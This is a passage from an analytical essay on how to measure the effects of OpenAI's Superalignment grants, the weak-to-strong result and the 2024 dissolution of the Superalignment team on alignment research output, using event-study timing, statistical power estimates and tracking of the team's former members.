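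Nobody seems to have collected the papers that came out of the programme. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges an OpenAI Superalignment grant to one of its authors. It appeared that July, about three months after the money was due, and concerns governance, which was not among the directions OpenAI named. The same author also acknowledges Stanford Data Science, and the co-authors list many other funders. The grant probably supported the author during this and other work, but a count based on acknowledgements would attribute the whole paper to the programme.

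### What could still separate the result from the money

Scalable oversight is one possible comparison because the call named it and OpenAI's December paper was about something else. If scalable oversight research grew about as much as weak-to-strong research, relative to topics elsewhere in machine learning, the money or OpenAI's endorsement would be a likelier cause than the December result. But OpenAI also published a scalable oversight paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, around the middle of 2024. If the fastest projects take three months, the first papers from projects begun when the grant money was due would appear in mid-July, and the first papers prompted by the critics paper would appear in about October. For roughly three months, new scalable oversight papers could reflect the grants but not the critics paper. If the typical project takes six months, most of the funded papers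 would appear after this period.

The two topics also started with very different numbers of papers. Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalization as a research direction, so almost no earlier papers used that name. Its percentage growth therefore means little. The analyst could instead compare the number of added papers, or measure a broader topic that includes older work on learning from unreliable labels.

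Comparing eligible with ineligible researchers is less promising, because few people were ineligible. University staff, students, nonprofits and independent researchers could all apply, and OpenAI could make grants in most countries, according to the terms reproduced in Grantable's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. The main group left out was company staff doing research for their employers. They make a poor comparison group because they had more access to compute and some worked for OpenAI's competitors.

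Papers that cite the result can help if the analyst checks their dates. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared in May, about a month after the grant money was due, so the money is unlikely to have started the project. It cites work in weak supervision, the established field of training models on unreliable labels, which suggests that its authors were already familiar with similar methods, as one would expect of an early response to a result. They might still have begun the work to support a grant application, which their acknowledgements would not necessarily reveal. NeurIPS submissions are also due in May, which could explain the exact month.

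A citation alone is weaker evidence of influence. *A Moral Imperative* (2024) appeared in March, about when applicants were due to hear back, but it is mainly about keeping language models aligned with changing human values. It cites the OpenAI paper by Burns and colleagues as one of several sources on superalignment in general, so the weak-to-strong finding may have had little influence on the choice of subject.

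By early 2025, publication dates no longer show whether a paper was prompted by the weak-to-strong result or by a grant. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (February 2025), which derives limits on how well a strong model can do with a weak supervisor and concludes that too much training on weak labels is harmful, could have begun soon after the result or after a grant arrived. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (March 2025) also cites the result, and its acknowledgements list German public funding but no OpenAI grant. A response without an OpenAI grant was therefore not necessarily unfunded, since researchers with flexible money from elsewhere could follow up on the result without applying to OpenAI.

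Suppose 100 papers build on the result within 18 months and 10 of them acknowledge the programme. If a third of funded papers fail to mention their grant, 15 of the 100 were funded. Some of the other 85 may come from rejected applicants who would not have started the work without the call, so they cannot all be counted as responses to the result. With about 2,650 rejected proposals, rejected applicants could easily have written more of the papers than the winners did.

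OpenAI used both the result and the grants to attract newcomers to alignment. Burns told his audience that they could contribute without a background in the field, and OpenAI made the same appeal in the grants announcement. An increase in first-time alignment authors is therefore less informative here than it would normally be, because either the result or the grants could explain it.

The analyst could learn more from which research directions the newcomers entered. Someone from weak supervision had an obvious intellectual reason to move into weak-to-strong research. If equally inexperienced people also entered scalable oversight and the other named directions in early 2024, the new weak-to-strong result would explain less of the movement. It would also help to see which fellows stayed after their year of funding, although some might leave because the research had disappointed them.

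### The three events on one calendar

The next table gives the month in which a paper would appear if a researcher started on the date shown and took 6 or 12 months.

| Event | Date | Paper after 6 months | Paper after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monosemanticity paper | 4 October 2023 | April 2024 | October 2024 |
| OpenAI's paper, code and grant call | 14 December 2023 | June 2024 | December 2024 |
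| Replies to applicants due | 17 March 2024 | September 2024 | March 2025 |
| Grant money due | about 17 April 2024 | October 2024 | April 2025 |
| End of OpenAI's Superalignment team | May 2024 | November 2024 | May 2025 |

A paper posted in October 2024 could be a slow response to Anthropic's result or a fairly quick product of an OpenAI grant. One posted that December could have begun with OpenAI's result a year earlier, with a grant in April, or with a researcher's change of plans after the Superalignment team closed. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* dates the closure to May 2024, after the team's two leaders left.

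The overlap is large even if everyone starts work on the day of the event. If completion lags are spread evenly between 6 and 12 months, papers prompted by Anthropic's result would appear from early April to early October 2024, and those prompted by OpenAI's result from mid-June to mid-December. About 61% of Anthropic's would fall within OpenAI's period. About a third of the papers prompted by OpenAI's result would appear after the first grant-funded ones. If the team closed in mid-May, about five-sixths of the grant-funded papers would appear when the effects of the closure would also show up. The closure could have led to cancelled projects, and the lost papers might offset some of the extra ones from the grants.

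Topic labels can help separate the effects of the two results, because a sparse autoencoder paper is easy to tell apart from a weak-to-strong paper, but they are less useful for the grants, which covered both subjects. The clearest evidence about the grants' effect would come from named recipients with known payment dates. Those dates should fall well after the October result, since outsiders could not have applied before the December call.

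### Whether $10 million would show

OpenAI's programme was substantial for alignment, but other new funding was available at the time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported $21.29 million for its funding round in the second half of 2023, though not all of that was for alignment. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes another fund of more than $10 million, which AI companies and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023. OpenAI was one of its backers, and Kindora's list includes a $1 million payment labelled for the fund in the same tax year as the Superalignment grants. OpenAI's programme makes up about a quarter of the three totals combined. Its share of all alignment funding was smaller, since these totals leave out spending inside companies, ordinary university budgets and other philanthropy. For example, Open Philanthropy had recommended $562,128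 over two years for interpretability research at Northeastern University.

To see whether an event study could detect the grants, suppose the 50 awards lead to 100 papers over two years, and a third of them are on interpretability. That adds about 17 interpretability papers a year. The public tracker described earlier found 370 safety papers at three conferences in 2024. If about a third were on interpretability, the topic had roughly 120 papers a year. With a comparison topic twice that size, chance variation alone gives a standard error of

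$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{120} + \tfrac{1}{120} + \tfrac{1}{240} + \tfrac{1}{240}} = 0.158$$

The estimate would have to exceed 0.31, a rise of about 36% or 44 papers, to be significant at the 5% level. The grants would add only 14%.

Studying a smaller topic doesn't solve the problem. Suppose scalable oversight had 24 papers a year and the grants added 12, while the comparison topic stayed at 240. The estimate would be $\ln(36/24) = 0.41$ with a standard error of 0.28, so even a 50% increase would not be statistically significant. A few funded papers would stand out in weak-to-strong research, which had almost no papers before, but the analyst could not separate the funded papers from responses to the result.

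The call for proposals may have had a larger effect than the money. If 5% of the rejected proposals each led to a paper that the applicants would not otherwise have written, that would be about 130 papers, more than the assumed 100 from the winners. None would include a grant acknowledgement, and many could appear as early as the responses to the weak-to-strong paper.

Later funding programmes limit how long the analyst can wait for more data. Schmidt Sciences, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies, had chosen 27 projects for a $10 million AI safety programme by March 2025 (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research in July 2025. Papers from the second year of an OpenAI grant would overlap with early papers from these programmes.

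OpenAI's application records would allow a much more sensitive test than paper counts. If each proposal came from a different applicant, and about half of the 50 winners and 40% of the others later published on alignment, the standard error of the difference would be about seven percentage points. If the true gap were 20 points, a test would then find a statistically significant difference about 80% of the time. But because so few applicants won, the winners were probably much stronger researchers than the average applicant. Comparing only proposals near the cutoff would make the groups more similar, but might leave only a dozen or two winners.

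## The May 2024 dissolution of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team five months after announcing the grants. The team lost its leaders and its claim on the company's compute. Nobody had published a negative result that could explain the decision, so if the team's members then did less alignment research, that would suggest the work had depended on resources. But the team had apparently been losing resources for months, which makes the event hard to date.

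### The team's ten months

OpenAI launched the team on 5 July 2023 and set itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike tweeted that most of the company's previous alignment team had joined. The launch therefore partly regrouped people who already did this work.

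OpenAI also promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their compute toward the 20% too. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said the team never learned how the company would calculate the figure. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have provided a very small share by May 2024 without breaking the promise.

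Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It had an ordinary compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. Five of these people said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then rehired him after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win it compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

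Some safety staff left before the team closed. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) names William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, the last of whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information. Press reports from April 2024 said OpenAI had also fired Pavel Izmailov, another author of the weak-to-strong paper, over alleged leaks. Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations within hours of each other in mid-May. On Friday 17 May, the day after Leike's last day, Wired reported that the team no longer existed. John Schulman, another co-founder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024). OpenAI told the roughly 25 people remaining on the team that it was moving them elsewhere in the company.

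Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities until he reached a breaking point. In posts quoted by CNN (2024), he said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more closely with its other research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago". Altman conceded that the company had a lot more to do on safety. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then set out an approach that Kahn describes as relying much more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Leike and OpenAI gave different reasons for the team's end, but by both accounts the change began before 17 May.

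### Dating a gradual withdrawal

If the team had less compute from late 2023, an analyst who uses 17 May as the event date should expect nonzero lead coefficients, which would reflect a real effect of the earlier cuts.

In an invented example, the team starts 10 projects a month until November 2023, 6 a month from December to May while compute is short, and none from June 2024 on. As before, 20% of projects finish after three months, 50% after six and 30% after nine. The last column shows what would have happened if the team had continued with its reduced compute.

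| Months | Papers a month | Papers a month without the dissolution |
|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2024 | 10 | 10 |
| March–May 2024 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| June–August 2024 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| September–November 2024 | 4.8 | 6 |
| December 2024–February 2025 | 1.8 | 6 |
| From March 2025 | 0 | 6 |

With May as the event, the baseline month is April. If the comparison topic stays constant, the leads for February and earlier are $\ln(10/9.2) = 0.083$, which is far too small to detect in counts of this size. In June the number of papers is 22% below the baseline. All of this drop comes from the earlier shortage, since no project prevented by the dissolution could have produced a paper before September, but it could be mistaken for an immediate response to the dissolution. The estimated fall for September is 48%, although the dissolution itself reduced that month's papers by only 20%, from 6 to 4.8.

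If the event is dated from November 2023, the leads are zero and the lags measure the whole withdrawal, both the shortage and the closure. This is probably the better main date for papers, but the baseline is awkward. The team launched only four months before the board crisis, so few projects begun with its resources would have led to papers by then. A baseline from before July 2023 would describe the older alignment team. If the sixth source is right that compute was short from the start, resources may also have fallen less in November than the other accounts imply. OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets would show when the team lost capacity, but the company does not appear to have published them.

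Job moves need a separate date because they have no completion lag. Aschenbrenner, for example, left before the dissolution, so his departure cannot be one of its effects, though it could be an effect of the events of November 2023.

### Resources, leaders and reputation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a negative result when it announced in March 2025 that it was cutting back its SAE research. OpenAI's Superalignment team had published no comparable negative result. Burns and colleagues had called their weak-to-strong results highly encouraging. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), the team's main SAE paper, found that larger SAEs generally did better on its measures of quality. If members dropped these agendas after May 2024, discouraging results from their own team are an unlikely reason.

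OpenAI's managers could still have lost confidence in the research without publishing anything. Altman and Brockman's emphasis on testing current models is compatible with that. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* describes a theory that management no longer expected human-level AI soon and so cut resources, but adds that recent statements by Schulman contradict it. A commentary in Lawfare concludes instead that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. The team would have lost resources in any of these cases, but a manager's informed doubts would be evidence about the merits of the research agendas, while a budget cut for commercial reasons would not.

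A fall in SAE research at OpenAI could also reflect the loss of people who knew how to run such projects, even if there had been enough compute. Before they left, Sutskever and Leike had led the team and set its direction, and Sutskever had been its best advocate for compute. Jeffrey Wu, who is credited in Gao and colleagues' paper with managing its core researchers, had also left by late August.

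The type of project that declined could help separate these explanations. A compute shortage should mainly reduce experiments on large models, while a loss of leadership should also affect small experiments and theory. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. But it did not block all of them, since Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most capable models.

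The dissolution also affected OpenAI's reputation as an employer. Alignment researchers who might have applied there could join another laboratory instead, and existing staff could leave even if they still had enough compute. This would move research between companies without necessarily reducing the total amount.

### Following people instead of topics

A count of papers by topic would probably not show the closure of such a small team, especially as outsiders were taking up its ideas. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, discussed earlier, and *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* both appeared in May 2024. Such papers followed from the December result and could have kept the topic growing even if everyone at OpenAI had stopped working on it.

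An analyst could follow the team's members instead. Burns and colleagues list 12 authors on their paper, which they describe as a joint project of the Superalignment Generalization team. The paper came out before the dissolution, so its author list does not depend on what those people did afterwards. But at least four of the 12 (Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov) had left by the time OpenAI reassigned the team, so the list covers at most eight of the roughly 25 people who remained.

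Adding the five extra names from the June 2024 SAE paper would bias the sample, because it would bring in only people who published after the dissolution and leave out colleagues whose projects had collapsed. The members would then look more productive than they were. Some of the five also had only an advisory role. OpenAI's alignment papers from before July 2023 are a safer source of names because most of the older alignment team joined Superalignment, though a few people on those papers never did.

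The comparison group could be alignment researchers at other laboratories who published at a similar rate, on similar topics, before July 2023. The analyst should assign people to groups by their employer before the board crisis and keep them there, even if they later change employers. Google DeepMind is probably a better source of comparisons than Anthropic, because Anthropic hired Leike, and his arrival may have changed what his new colleagues worked on. Google is also an imperfect comparison, since Axios notes that it and Meta had dispersed safety teams too.

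For each person, the analyst would record employer, topic and output separately, because a single measure such as the number of alignment papers from OpenAI would fall whether someone moved to Anthropic, changed subject or stopped publishing. It is also better to count each distinct paper once, since adding up each person's publications would count the weak-to-strong paper 12 times, once for each author.

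### Papers that appear after a team has gone

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced the sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper on 6 June, 20 days after the news of the dissolution. The paper has nine authors and credits the Superalignment Interpretability team. A monthly count of publications would therefore place one of the team's largest studies just after the team closed.

Most of the research must have been done before the closure, but some of the authors probably kept working on the paper after 17 May, because it uses a definition from Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which came out the following week.

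The author list is also a poor guide to who was still at OpenAI. Willison, in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, notes that two of the nine people listed, Sutskever and Leike, had left within the past month. The paper's statement of contributions credits them only with managing and leading the Superalignment team. An analyst who relied on bylines would wrongly record both as OpenAI interpretability researchers in June 2024.

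Completion lags also affect the people who moved. Someone who changed employer in the summer of 2024 had to settle in and start a new project before publishing again. A year without papers would not be unusual, so the analyst should probably follow people for at least two years before concluding that they had stopped publishing.

### Where the members went

At least seven of the 12 weak-to-strong authors had left OpenAI by late August 2024. Four were Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists the other three, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Wu, among those who left after Sutskever and Leike. The article does not mention the remaining five authors, some of whom may also have left.

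Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, told Goldman that about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers more than the Superalignment team. He said people had given up one by one, which suggests the dissolution may have been only one of several causes of the departures.

Leike is the clearest case of a member continuing the same work elsewhere. He joined Anthropic in May 2024 and announced that his new team would study scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. He and Burns co-wrote a June 2025 paper on drawing out a model's abilities without human labels, a problem close to weak-to-strong generalization. If most members had done this, the closure would have moved the research without ending it. That would suggest that they still believed in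 the agenda and that another employer was willing to pay for it.

Kokotajlo said that some people who stayed at OpenAI had joined teams where they could work on similar projects. This fits OpenAI's account of integration, so the disappearance of the team's name from author credits is not evidence that its research ended.

A move to different work is harder to interpret. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, contributed to a March 2025 OpenAI paper on monitoring AI models' written reasoning. They may have changed topic because of the reorganisation, or because models that reason in writing had become common and raised new problems. Gao also continued to publish on interpretability, so a study that assigned each person a single topic would misdescribe his work.

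Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. If a researcher at a private company publishes nothing, an analyst cannot tell whether they have stopped doing alignment research or are doing it in secret. The same problem can arise inside OpenAI. Kokotajlo alleged a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. If Kokotajlo is right, the number of papers could have fallen more than the amount of research.

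Comparing members who moved with members who stayed may not show whether resources mattered, because the people who believed most strongly in the agenda were probably also the most likely to leave for a place where they could pursue it. If those who went to a laboratory with more compute for alignment continued with the agenda while those who stayed dropped it, the difference would partly reflect their earlier beliefs.

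### What can be learned from a dozen people

Seven departures out of 12 is a high rate, but the size of the comparison group affects whether it differs significantly from the rate at other laboratories. If two of 12 comparison researchers had changed employer, Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small counts, would give a p-value of 0.09. If 20 of 120 had, which is the same rate, the test would give about 0.003.

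Both tests assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful here. Members may have left because Leike did, or followed a friend to the same employer. If all their decisions were linked in this way, the 12 people would amount to a single observation. Placebo tests on other research teams would then be more appropriate, but few other laboratories have alignment teams of similar size.

Changes in output are even harder to detect. Suppose the 12 authors produce 18 distinct alignment papers in the two years before the event and 9 in the two years after. If the counts vary as Poisson variables do, the standard error of the change is

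$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{18} + \tfrac{1}{9}} = 0.41$$

The change is $\ln(9/18) = -0.69$, or 1.7 standard errors. A halving of output would therefore not be statistically significant at the 5% level, even before accounting for chance variation in the comparison group.

Interviews could fill some of the gaps in the quantitative data. An analyst could ask each team member which projects they abandoned, when they lost compute and whether they would have continued with more of it. People who left in a dispute may remember the shortage as worse than it was, and those who stayed may be reluctant to criticise their employer. If OpenAI allowed access, the analyst could check both groups' accounts against compute requests and the dates of experiments.

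### How OpenAI has organised alignment research since

OpenAI has reorganised its safety research several times since May 2024, so later changes in the work of former Superalignment members may have causes other than the team's dissolution. The AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, closed when its leader left in October 2024. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* describes how other teams absorbed it.

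In September 2024 Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI later broke it up and transferred its seven employees. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles. OpenAI had created the team to promote the company's mission, so it was not a direct successor to Superalignment despite its name. An analyst who identified alignment researchers by team name would wrongly count its staff.

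In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left and Saachi Jain became interim head. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this, but *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each take responsibility for a subject such as cybersecurity or biology.

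Alignment research at OpenAI has continued through these changes. In October 2026 the company defended its dismissal of three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and cited its publications on monitoring AI models and its Alignment blog as evidence of its investment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak believed he was dismissed for raising safety concerns, while OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information. Like the 2024 dissolution, the dismissals could affect where researchers want to work even if OpenAI's spending on alignment stays the same.

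Some research inside OpenAI will soon appear under other organisations' names. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, and Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to study the internals of OpenAI's models. A study that assigned papers to organisations by their authors' employers would not count any of this work as OpenAI research, even though the work would depend on OpenAI's models, data and staff.
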